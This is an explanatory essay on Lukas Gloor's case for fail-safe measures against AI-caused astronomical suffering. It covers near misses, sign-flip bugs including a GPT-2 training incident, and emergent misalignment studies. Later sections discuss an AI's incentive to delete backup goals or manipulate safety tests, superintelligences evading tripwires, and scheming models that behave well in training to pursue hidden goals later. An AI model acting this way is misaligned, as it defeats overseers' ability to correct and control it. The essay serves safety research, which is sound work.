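# Lukas Gloor's case for fail-safe measures in AI safety

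## Why try to make AI failures less bad as well as less likely?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field tries to make control of an AI less likely to fail by working on alignment, which means making the AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A smaller line of research looks for ways to make the outcome less terrible if control fails anyway. Lukas Gloor gave an early statement of this idea in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report (FRI-16-1) published by the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in June 2016. He was mainly concerned with futures in which an AI causes astronomical amounts of suffering, and he proposed "fail-safe" measures against them.

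FRI, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), was tiny. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers ran it without a budget in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. Gloor credits the report's central idea to Brian Tomasik, who had written an essay on risks of astronomical future suffering in 2013. He explains that FRI had not taken up the idea sooner because it had been busy with the question of whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. Gloor came to think that question less important because the field is broad, and some parts of it could be worth supporting whether or not the rest is.

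Two copies of the report have the same text but different subtitles. Gloor's 2016 copy is subtitled "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", while the later copy, with CLR's name on the title page, is subtitled "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". The later, milder subtitle fits the contents better, since Gloor never works out a ranking of the things FRI might do.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

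Gloor's concern is called "s-risk" for short. He and David Althaus set out the concept three months later in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which defined s-risks as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The current version, last edited in August 2019, instead refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where "significant" means large relative to the expected future suffering that people could do something about.

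Althaus and Gloor distinguish s-risks from existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for events that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but would contain no suffering. Now suppose the future holds 10³⁵ happy beings, and some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity's potential is hardly reduced, yet the number of victims is beyond anything in history. Althaus and Gloor count this event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk.

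How much weight such a case deserves depends on one's ethics. Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that these views differ in strictness. Some accept an act that increases suffering only if it also secures a much greater amount of good, while stricter ones hold that no amount of good can make up for certain forms of suffering. A related position, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says on its *About us* page that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness".

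### Gloor's argument

Gloor begins by listing what a very good outcome would require. The right group of people must build the AI that gains a decisive lead over its competitors. They must know how to give an AI favourable values or make it learn them. They must have a satisfying description of those values, either written down directly or produced by a procedure that extrapolates from what people want now. They may also need to get decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose) right and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor thinks that, barring luck, only success on all four counts leads safely to a flourishing future mostly free of suffering.

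Since so much can go wrong, Gloor concludes that it matters how badly it goes wrong, whereas most people who read such a list conclude only that they should work harder on each item. He defines "fail-safe" modestly in a footnote. If control fails, a fail-safe AI may still kill everyone, but it should at least cause less suffering than it would have without the measure.

Gloor's case for fail-safe measures has four premises: some failures to control AI would involve far more suffering than others, avoiding some outcomes is easier than achieving one precise outcome, few people work on such measures, and people with very different values can accept the work. He gives no estimates or experiments to support these premises. He describes the report as an overview and leaves the checking of fundamental assumptions to later work.

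### How much failures differ

Gloor argues that some AI failures would be worse than others because the amount of suffering would depend on details such as the AI's goals and the kinds of computation it runs. A powerful AI indifferent to suffering would build a great deal to pursue its goals, including factories, robot workers and supercomputers, and would probably spread into space for resources. Some of what it builds might be able to suffer, in some cases on an astronomical scale. Gloor notes that evolution produced many minds that can suffer, and takes this as weak evidence that the easiest ways of making a mind also make it able to suffer.

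This argument relies on the possibility that machines can suffer, which DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial. If only animals and people can suffer, an AI that kills everyone and fills space with unfeeling machinery leaves little suffering behind, and most of the failures Gloor describes would involve similar amounts of it. Conflict and cruelty among living beings would still cause suffering, but on a smaller scale unless the AI kept or bred them in vast numbers.

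The very bad failures may also be rare. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Rarity alone does not defeat the argument, as an invented example shows. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to build a controlled AI fails, and *q* the share of failures that are severe. A severe failure causes 100 units of suffering, any other failure causes 1 unit, and a success causes none. Expected suffering is then *p* × (100*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)).

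| | Chance of failure (*p*) | Severe share of failures (*q*) | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 2% | 1.49 |
| Fewer failures | 45% | 2% | 1.34 |
| Fewer severe failures | 50% | 1% | 0.995 |

In this example, severe failures occur in one attempt in a hundred but account for two thirds of the expected suffering. A fail-safe measure that halves their frequency therefore removes a third of the total, while alignment work that cuts the overall chance of failure by five percentage points removes a tenth. To match the fail-safe measure, alignment work would have to bring the chance of failure down to about 33%.

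The result depends on how much worse a severe failure is than other failures. If a severe failure caused only 5 units, the five-point cut would do more good than the halving. The two do equal good at 13.5 units. So Gloor needs a strong premise (differences of an order of magnitude or more, at these odds), and he expects differences far larger than that. The example also doesn't show whether halving the severe share takes as much effort as preventing one failure in ten.

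### Whether the worst outcomes are easier to avoid

Gloor's argument about effort rests on the length of his list. A flourishing future requires every item on it to go right, but avoiding a class of terrible futures might not. Althaus and Gloor later compared aiming for utopia to trying to hit a bull's-eye in the space of all possible outcomes.

In another context, their essay argues that astronomical suffering could come about by many separate routes, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. This creates a difficulty here, because anyone who wants to prevent such suffering entirely must close every route, which again requires many things to go right together. The premise survives in a weaker form, because closing one route lowers expected suffering even if the others stay open, whereas meeting three of Gloor's four conditions does not produce three quarters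 of a utopia.

Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines its subject as technical AI safety work aimed at preventing s-risks, which includes fail-safe measures. He finds it plausible that this work is "somewhat more tractable" than alignment because its goal is less ambitious, but he concedes that the key challenge may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. In that case most of the advantage disappears, because a designer who cannot reliably make a highly capable system pursue human values probably cannot reliably keep it from creating vast suffering either. The designer would save only the work of spelling out what human values are. Gloor's approach also depends on such guarantees, since it requires less control than classical AI safety does but still enough to avoid the worst outcomes predictably. DiGiovanni, writing after both,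 calls it unclear whether s-risks are more solvable than other long-term problems, which seems right given the evidence any of them offers.

Baumann's second argument for separate work is that it would be a striking coincidence if alignment research were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A reader of his post disagreed, noting that a search engine uses the same algorithms to answer very different queries. Similarly, if alignment is a general technique for giving an AI a goal, it would also work for the goal of preventing suffering. The reply in the thread was that developers will in practice aim their systems at human values or some economic goal, not at s-risk reduction. That is a fair reply, but it means the problem is persuading developers to choose that goal rather than engineering a way to pursue it.

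### Whether the work is still neglected

The subject was neglected in 2016, when Althaus and Gloor could name only their own institute as focusing mainly on s-risks. Baumann expected the neglect to last because companies have strong commercial reasons to want AI that reliably follows instructions, but none to pay for precautions against astronomical suffering.

Two texts from 2026 make a similar complaint about AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that shape AI. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a forum post by jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) that introduces their paper of the same title, argues that AI governance has largely overlooked large-scale intense suffering, whether it comes from human misuse, misaligned AI or AI aligned with flawed values. The first username belongs to Jonathan Leighton, whom *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* names as executive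 director of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. The other text, *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, proposes a field of study under that name. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research charity, lists the essay among its publications in its *Update and fundraising call* (2026) without naming an individual author.

Both texts come from people whose organisations exist to reduce suffering, and neither gives a count of researchers or funding. The organisations' budgets are better evidence. The Center for Reducing Suffering has the equivalent of about three full-time staff and wants $100,000 to hire one or two researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) to support a 2026 plan with three to five hires. Ten years after Gloor's report, the field still consists of a few small charities.

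The governance texts also support Gloor less directly than they appear to. They are evidence that few people pursue the aim, but not that technical fail-safe measures are what is missing. Leighton and his co-author locate the underlying problem more in society's values than in technology.

DiGiovanni cautions that if people with other goals end up doing the same work, it is less neglected than a count of s-risk researchers would suggest. There are signs of this overlap. CLR contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour turns malicious more generally, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed it up. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects many of its governance proposals to overlap with mainstream ones, such as better evaluation of AI systems and international cooperation. In *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, the centre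 doubts that AI in general is still neglected, but lists worst-case AI safety among the subareas that are.

### Whether other value systems can agree

Gloor considers his measures positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", under virtually all value systems. The goal is hard to object to, because hardly anyone wants vast suffering, but a particular measure could still be objectionable. A safeguard that shut down a well-functioning AI by mistake might prevent a flourishing future, and people who value that future would object. Baumann expects no strong trade-offs of this sort, arguing that engineers will design these systems from scratch and can build in both alignment and precautions.

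People can also accept a measure without prioritising it. Baumann grants that moral views which place great value on utopian outcomes will tend to prioritise alignment. In the invented example, counting a success as positive instead of zero changes the result once its value exceeds about seven times the harm of an ordinary failure. The five-point cut in failures then does more good than halving the severe ones. Many people would value a flourishing civilisation far more than that, so they could welcome fail-safe research and still give it none of their own money.

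For people unsure which moral view is right, Althaus and Gloor suggest a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes in proportion to its plausibility. They think suffering reduction would win many votes because so many views give it weight. DiGiovanni describes a rival argument, also based on moral uncertainty, that preventing extinction should come first so that humanity survives to work out what matters. He replies that futures with s-risks also tend to be futures no longer guided by human values, so keeping options open requires avoiding those futures too.

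Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, draws on the ethics of risk to reach a stronger conclusion without adding up happiness and suffering. It can be right to speed through traffic to get an injured person to hospital, but not to endanger pedestrians merely to heighten someone's pleasure. He holds that, by the same reasoning, efforts to prevent extinction and secure a good future should generally not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Knutsson works partly at the Center for Reducing Suffering and gave Gloor feedback on the 2016 report, so he is not an outsider to this debate. Still, the principle rests on consent and fairness, which matter to many people who reject suffering-focused ethics.

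Alignment work could also make failures more severe even as it makes them less likely. The invented example treats the chance and severity of failure as independent, but an attempt that almost succeeds in giving an AI good goals could go wrong in a worse way than one that never came close. If the alignment work that cut failures from 50% to 45% also raised the share of failures that are severe from 2% to a little over 2.3%, expected suffering would return to its original level.

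## Which AI outcomes would contain the most suffering?

Gloor sorts the bad outcomes of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) into three types, according to how far the makers succeeded in shaping the AI's goals. A controlled AI gone bad has the goals its makers chose, but those goals are bad. In a near miss, the makers tried to give the AI good goals and almost succeeded. An uncontrolled AI has goals that its makers never intended, or never intended it to impose on the world.

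### Controlled AI with bad goals

Gloor's examples range from neglect to cruelty. Developers who care only about humans might build an AI that ignores the suffering of animals or unfamiliar digital minds. Religious fundamentalists might build one that punishes sinners. Others might give every living person a planet or galaxy to run without rules, and some of the new rulers would enjoy hurting people.

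A less obvious example is an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness minus suffering. Such an AI would accept suffering if avoiding it meant losing a greater amount of happiness. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend longer designing painless ones. Gloor thinks that an AI willing to cooperate with other value systems might avoid most of this suffering by giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy lives it could simulate, though he doesn't derive that figure.

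### Uncontrolled AI

The goals of an uncontrolled AI would probably have nothing to do with beings that can feel, unless its design imitated the human brain. The usual example is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Gloor expects the suffering to come from the means such an AI uses to reach its goal, and describes three ways this could happen.

One way an AI could cause suffering is through suffering subroutines, meaning worker robots or programs inside a larger AI that are able to suffer. Adding to Gloor's argument from evolution, Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide the workers' behaviour. They add that the workers might feel little joy to make up for it. Fear prompts a specific response, whereas joy encourages open-ended play that builds up an individual's own skills and friendships, which may be of little use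 in workers meant to be obedient. How common such workers would be depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few workers might have one.

The AI might also run ancestor simulations, which replay the evolution of life, to study human psychology or estimate how common aliens are and what they want. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals and people inside them would feel what happened to them. Finally, AIs from different civilisations might meet as they expand and go to war over resources, although they could compromise instead.

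Suffering is not the AI's goal in any of these cases, so the AI would do less damage than one that pursued suffering for its own sake. But an AI that is indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest benefit.

Sotala and Gloor later reclassified the outcomes by how the suffering arises instead of by how far the AI's makers succeeded. Their categories are suffering subroutines, "mind crime" (Bostrom's term, used here for harm to minds in an AI's simulations) and flawed realization, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but with a ruinous flaw. The same cause can now appear in more than one category, since an AI that cares only about humans might mistreat both its workers and its simulated animals. They also discuss suffering that a superintelligence could prevent, such as computer games full of sentient characters who exist only to be hurt.

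Extortion is an important later addition to Gloor's account. An AI in conflict with a rival that cares about suffering might try to win concessions by creating suffering minds or threatening to. This qualifies the earlier account because the AI would cause suffering deliberately, though still as a means to something else.

The 2026 scheme by jonleighton and david-veldran separates people who misuse AI from an AI that has escaped human control but faithfully pursues its society's flawed values. Gloor's first type covers both, since in each case the makers got the goals they wanted. The distinction matters for prevention because people who still control an AI can change their minds, while an AI acting on its own might make practices such as factory farming permanent.

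### Why an easily satisfied AI could be worse

If suffering is a by-product, its amount depends on how many resources the AI devotes to means such as simulations. Gloor credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the argument that this depends on opportunity cost, the value of what else the AI could do with those resources. Each simulation uses resources that a paperclip maximizer could have turned into paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has no better use for a galaxy's resources than making that paperclip slightly safer, so it can simulate every conceivable threat. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal is in a similar position.

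An invented model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an AI uses a share *s* of its resources for simulations that help it anticipate dangers, and its chance of success is *p*(*s*) = 1 − 0.1e^(−50*s*). Without simulations it succeeds 90% of the time, and each further simulation helps less than the one before. The maximizer maximizes its expected output of paperclips, (1 − *s*)*p*(*s*). Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(50*s*) = 5.1 − 5*s*, so it uses about 3.2% of its resources for simulations. The protector maximizes only *p*(*s*), which keeps rising with *s*, so it uses all of its resources for simulations.

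| Share spent on simulations (*s*) | Chance of success, *p*(*s*) | Expected paperclips, (1 − *s*)*p*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 0.900 |
| 3.2% (maximizer's choice) | 98.0% | 0.948 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.899 |
| 100% (protector's choice) | almost 100% | 0 |

The protector runs about 31 times as many simulations as the maximizer. This result doesn't depend much on the number 50 in the formula, which sets how quickly simulations yield benefits. With any other value, the maximizer would still spend at most about 4% on simulations, because even perfect safety would raise its expected output by only a ninth.

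But even 3.2% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars could support about 3 × 10³⁴ minds, based on an estimate cited by Sotala and Gloor that a single star could support 10²⁵. The model also assumes that the protector uses resources only for simulations, when it might prefer weapons or armour that contain no minds. And Gloor grants that protectors may be easier to compromise with. A maximizer could offer a protector something it values in return for help with making paperclips, and the protector would then behave more like a maximizer. The argument is a reason to worry more about easily satisfied goals, but it doesn't show that a maximizer would be safe.

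### Near misses

An AI with almost good goals may be more dangerous than one with good goals or one with goals unrelated to minds, because it might use most of its resources to create minds. Gloor imagines an AI told to fill the universe with beings living in good conditions. If a programming mistake or a loophole made those conditions bad, the AI would create suffering beings wherever it could. An AI with the right goals might also cause unforeseen harm if it reasoned from poor starting assumptions or used a faulty decision theory.

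Brian Tomasik describes two similar cases on his website, Reducing Suffering. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI for as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. In "SignFlip", an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI works to produce what people hate most. Tomasik treats SignFlip as a toy example. He expects far less suffering per mind in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the AI in MisconfiguredMinds isn't aiming at suffering.

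Gloor suggests that the risk of near misses first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. Without any research, AIs would have goals unrelated to human values, so a near miss would be almost impossible. Perfect research would remove the risk by giving AIs the intended goals. Whether another project reduces the risk therefore depends on whether the field has passed the peak.

Alignment work could increase expected suffering even while making failure less likely. Suppose, as in the invented example, that a severe failure is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, and that alignment work cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 45% but raises the severe share of failures from 2% to 3%. Expected suffering is then 0.45 × (100 × 0.03 + 0.97), or about 1.79, up from 1.49. If the severe share stayed at 3%, further work would have to cut the chance of failure to about 37.5% to bring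 expected suffering back to 1.49.

But Tomasik's curve covers only near misses, and he doubts they cause more suffering overall than other outcomes. An AI with most human values might refuse to create the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate them whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned one.

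Even a very small chance of a sign flip could still make it harmful on balance to give an AI a concern for suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. The concern could remove at most that millionth, whereas flipping it would produce the maximum. The concern would then do more expected harm than good if the chance of a flip exceeded one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no overall conclusion from it, which is wise, because nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately enough to settle the question.

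To guard against such errors, Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that the makers of an AI should keep its design far from that of any AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He calls an AI with such an outcome a hyperexistential risk. An AI that maximises an exact description of human values, *V*, breaks this rule because a small error could turn it into one that maximises −*V*. It is also a convenient target for extortion, since the worst possible threat can be read off from *V*.

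Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals but prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would do limited tasks, avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved, and contain no full account of human values, especially not the parts that identify fates worse than death. Reversing its goals would then lead to nothing worse than a world turned into paperclips. He thinks this is feasible because few AI designs would produce fates worse than death, whereas the design of any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to that of one that could destroy it. The drawback is that early systems could not aim to learn everything people value, so the attempt at utopia would have to wait.

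### Reversed goals in real systems

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign while training GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers were training the model to continue a text in ways that people would rate highly, with a penalty to keep the output close to natural language. A change to the code reversed the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while it was trained towards the worst possible ratings. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

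The incident shows that a single bug can turn information about what people dislike into a goal that the resulting system can pursue competently. It also fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave out details of what is worst, since the raters' very low marks gave the reversed model its target. But it is little evidence of how often such bugs would survive testing. Anyone who had read a few samples would have seen the problem, and the researchers suggested letting any rater halt the training.

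Emergent misalignment is a broader change in behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code alone, and it began telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues describe this result in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) and note that later researchers produced the effect even with training examples that each look harmless.

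They then trained eight openly available models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them outside the subject of the training for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, which suggests that the bad answers caused the change. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score, and Qwen's unusual architecture may have made the training method less effective.

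*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity. Removing them throughout training cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made it misbehave. So the original model already contained what it needed to misbehave, much as *V* needs only a change of sign to become Yudkowsky's −*V*.

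These experiments make near misses more believable but don't show that they are likely. Betley and colleagues trained their models on bad data, whereas a near miss starts from an honest attempt to do well. The models' vicious answers are also far less serious than suffering on a galactic scale. And since some models barely changed, designers may be able to reduce how close a model is to bad behaviour.

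### Does alignment work reduce suffering overall?

Sotala and Gloor recommended general alignment work in 2017. They reasoned that most people's values oppose vast suffering, so an AI that shared those values would try to prevent it. But to DiGiovanni, solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Gloor's examples of controlled AI show why it isn't sufficient, since the makers in those cases got exactly the AI they wanted.

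In 2018 Gloor considered this question for what he called downside-focused value systems, which in practice give priority to making bad outcomes less likely. He concluded that alignment was probably good by the standards of these value systems, but that its results could vary widely. An AI with compassionate goals would run fewer or cruder simulations and accept slightly less efficient workers to spare them pain. He expected most near misses in alignment to be no worse than an ordinary uncontrolled AI, but thought a few could be exceptionally bad. He rated alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to those few cases, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them.

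In a comment on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor wrote that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI, and that those failures arguably account for most of the expected suffering. He feared alignment that works well in some respects while the overall result goes wrong.

A reply, apparently by Baumann, questioned this. A completely misaligned AI could still cause suffering as a by-product or come into conflict with aligned AIs. Some designs may be worse than either full alignment or no alignment, but it wasn't obvious to him that alignment efforts make those designs more likely. Even if they did, he added, some people are already working on alignment, so further work might reduce near misses.

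Extortion by threatening to create suffering works only against an AI that cares about suffering, so it requires that someone has at least partly succeeded at alignment. But the AI that carries out the threat would most likely be misaligned. More alignment work therefore increases the number of possible victims of extortion while reducing the number of possible extortionists.

Baumann's last point matters most for anyone deciding what to work on now. OpenAI was already training models on human ratings in 2019, so a world where nobody tries to align AI is no longer an option. Researchers still face Tomasik's question of whether the next piece of research comes before or after the peak in near-miss risk. Tomasik, Gloor and Baumann don't estimate where that peak is.

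## What measures did Gloor propose, and what became of them?

Some of Gloor's proposals concern AI that its makers control. He wanted to spread concern for animals and unfamiliar kinds of minds, persuade people with different values to cooperate, and fund the AI project with the best values or the best approach to cooperation. These measures work only if the makers get the AI they intend, so Gloor reserves the term "fail-safe" for safety research aimed at the worst failures and for "graceful fails", which limit the damage once control has failed.

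### Aiming safety research at the worst failures

Because a partial solution to alignment could be worse than none, Gloor wanted researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress would be unlikely to end in disaster. Researchers would have to compare methods by how badly they fail as well as by how often they work. For example, Gloor asks whether writing down an AI's goals explicitly is more likely to go wrong than "indirect normativity", in which the AI works out what people would want after careful reflection. He also asks whether corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) would reduce s-risks. He leaves both questions open. A year later, Yudkowsky advised keeping a full account of human values out of early AIs, which is one possible answer.

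For uncontrolled AI, Gloor suggested finding the type of design whose failures would cause the most suffering, then working on ways to control or shut down systems of that type. Most alignment researchers have reason to avoid designs that are hard to control. But someone who only wants to rule out the worst outcomes needs less control, so they can work on whichever design is most likely to produce superintelligence. Gloor added the condition that uncontrolled AI must be worse on average than nearly controlled AI. His later view that the worst failures would not arise if nobody tried to align AI puts that condition in doubt.

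His main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. DeepMind had recently had success with the method, and Gloor thought it "not unlikely" that the first superintelligence would use it as its top level of control. He feared that such a system would "wirehead", meaning take control of its own reward signal and hold it at the maximum. A clever system might first take over the world and colonise other galaxies to protect the signal, which would make it resemble the paperclip protector. Gloor therefore recommended work on giving such systems values and on letting operators interrupt them safely.

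Gloor's forecast was about half right. Leading models in 2026 first learn to predict enormous amounts of text and then undergo reinforcement learning. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, credit reinforcement learning with significant improvements in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether the model has succeeded. Gloor's argument that wireheading would make this method's failures especially bad is weaker, because it needs a system that wants the reward itself. A reward makes a model repeat certain behaviour, but the resulting model may care about the task, about pleasing people or about nothing in particular.

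Gloor also considered a future in which people learn to copy human brains in software before they build advanced AI by other means. AI in that future would probably be more brain-like and have more human-like values, which creates a risk of cruelty and near misses. He considered this case less urgent because it seemed further off. Language models arrived first, but they also pick up human traits from text, so part of the worry applies to them.

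Gloor cautions that this work must not speed up AI development, either in general or for the hard-to-control designs that researchers are trying to make safer. He doesn't explain how to prevent that. A technique that makes a system easier to control also makes it more useful to customers, which attracts money to that design.

### Backup goals and dummy goals

A backup goal would be simpler and less ambitious than an AI's main goal, and would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. Gloor admitted that people with different values would have to agree on the tests, and that the switch would have to happen when it should and at no other time. He thought graceful fails would be easiest to introduce where near misses are the danger, because researchers trying to align an AI already take the risks seriously.

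Gloor proposed dummy goals for projects that take fewer precautions. Researchers would run their early tests with a goal that is easy to program, is interesting enough to show progress in general intelligence, and would lead to a comparatively benign outcome if the AI unexpectedly leapt to superintelligence. It is hard to get a project that doesn't worry about safety to care about this, but Gloor hoped researchers might be receptive early on, while they still think such a leap very unlikely.

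Both ideas conflict with Gloor's argument that an easily satisfied AI may run more simulations. A safe backup or dummy goal would therefore have to limit the means the AI uses as well as the result it seeks.

Caspar Oesterheld, whom Gloor thanks for contributing ideas, wrote a paper on "backup utility functions". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest. According to Tobias Baumann's summary in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, the backup function should be cautious and focus on preventing the worst outcomes. For example, it might make the AI risk-averse, so that it would rather compromise with other agents than fight them.

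An AI might have reason to remove such a backup. Suppose it expects to score 100 by pursuing its main goal, but only 10 on that same goal if the backup takes over. It then gains 90 by deleting the backup before anything can trigger it. Baumann suggests putting both goals into one function:

*U* = *U*(main) if the main goal passes the test, and *U*(backup) if it fails.

Caution after a failed test is then part of the AI's goal, so there is no separate safeguard for it to delete. Baumann says only that this might work, and the AI could still have an incentive to manipulate the test. If a pass allows a score of 100 and a fail allows at most 10, an AI that can influence the result will try to pass whether or not its main goal is sound. The test would have to depend on something the AI can't change.

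Arora and colleagues studied a much simpler version of the switching problem. They wanted a model to attempt a task when it was likely to succeed and otherwise to take a safe fallback, such as admitting that it didn't know the answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and an amount *c* in between for the fallback. A model that maximises its expected reward should attempt the task only when its chance of success is greater than *c*.

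Standard training often failed to produce this behaviour. The researchers trained a small network to either cross a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With one common algorithm, the network almost stopped retreating when the reward for doing so was 0.1. At 0.2, it still crossed the maze sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tested from 0.3 upwards, it learned to retreat every time. A network that almost always retreats rarely completes a crossing it could learn from, so further training barely changes it.

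Their solution was to maximise (1 − *c*) log *p*(success) + *c* log(1 − *p*(error)). The logarithm gives successes more weight when they are rarer, so training keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model therefore declined to answer at least 73% of the time.

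So a model can learn when to give up without anyone labelling the cases that are too hard for it. But a program checked every answer during training, and Gloor's backup would need a comparable check for whether an AI's goals are sound, which nobody has.

### Baumann's longer list

Baumann credits Gloor with suggesting that safety measures against s-risks should complement alignment work, and tries to make that suggestion more concrete. He says he has only collected ideas and explained their relevance, and warns that many, perhaps all, may prove infeasible.

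Baumann borrows the principle of redundancy from engineering, which means using several safeguards in case one fails. Designers might give an AI a rule against creating suffering and train a separate network to shut it down if it plans to break the rule. They might also make the AI ask for approval before creating any new sentient being. Another idea is a "tripwire", such as a fake opportunity to gain power through extortion that shuts down any AI that takes it. Baumann also extends a proposal for AIs to debate in front of a human judge. One team would argue for a plan, another would look for flaws, and a third would argue specifically that the plan could lead to astronomical suffering.

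Five independent safeguards that each failed half the time would all fail at once only about 3% of the time. But they would not be independent if the AI had both a reason and the ability to remove them all. Baumann regards this incentive as the central problem. He also expects that a superintelligent AI could recognise tripwires and find ways around them.

Gloor argues that crude restrictions might still do more to reduce s-risks than to align an AI. An AI that cannot use its preferred method will look for the closest one its designers forgot to forbid. This substitute probably won't be what people want, but it may involve less suffering than the original plan. This approach requires designers to recognise suffering, though, and Baumann's example of progress is a system that assesses pain in sheep, which is far from detecting it in an unfamiliar digital mind.

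Baumann also develops the idea behind dummy goals. He proposes test environments in which an AI doesn't need to model other minds, because an AI would need such models both to mistreat simulated people and to extort others. This would be hard to arrange for a language model, which learns about human minds as it learns to predict what people write.

### Gloor's second thoughts

In a comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor later wrote that he considered most of the ideas he had suggested in the 2016 report inapplicable and far too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's list for similar reasons.

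He didn't go through the proposals one by one. A likely weakness of backup and dummy goals is that they assume a designer can write down an AI's goal and attach a second one. The makers of language models can't do this, because any goals their models have result from training.

Gloor tentatively preferred research on bargaining, on threats and the decision theory behind them, and on surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats away from what an agent's owner cares about. He also favoured ways for an AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step towards making the world safe, before anyone has fully specified human values. He kept his original aim and still thought it very unlikely that alignment research in general would coincide completely with the research that best reduces s-risks.

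### Training models to fail less severely

Julian Stastny returned to Gloor's aim in *Plan B* (2025), a talk he gave that February while working for CLR, with a method suited to language models. He asked whether training could give a model better traits even if it stayed misaligned. For example, an AI without spite would not want to hurt others for the sake of it, and one that gained little from extra resources would have less reason to risk a fight over them. Stastny was very uncertain which traits would help, and recommended Lukas Finnveden's post on backup plans and cooperative AI to anyone interested.

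Stastny gives several reasons why someone might be able to improve a misaligned model but not align it, starting from the case of a "scheming" AI, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give the AI this reason to behave well, so training may leave the details of that goal unsettled and open to influence. The AI may also use some of the same internal mechanisms for its good behaviour and its hidden aims, in which case training one would change the other. And since lying about every goal is risky when researchers are looking for lies, the AI might conceal only some of its goals.

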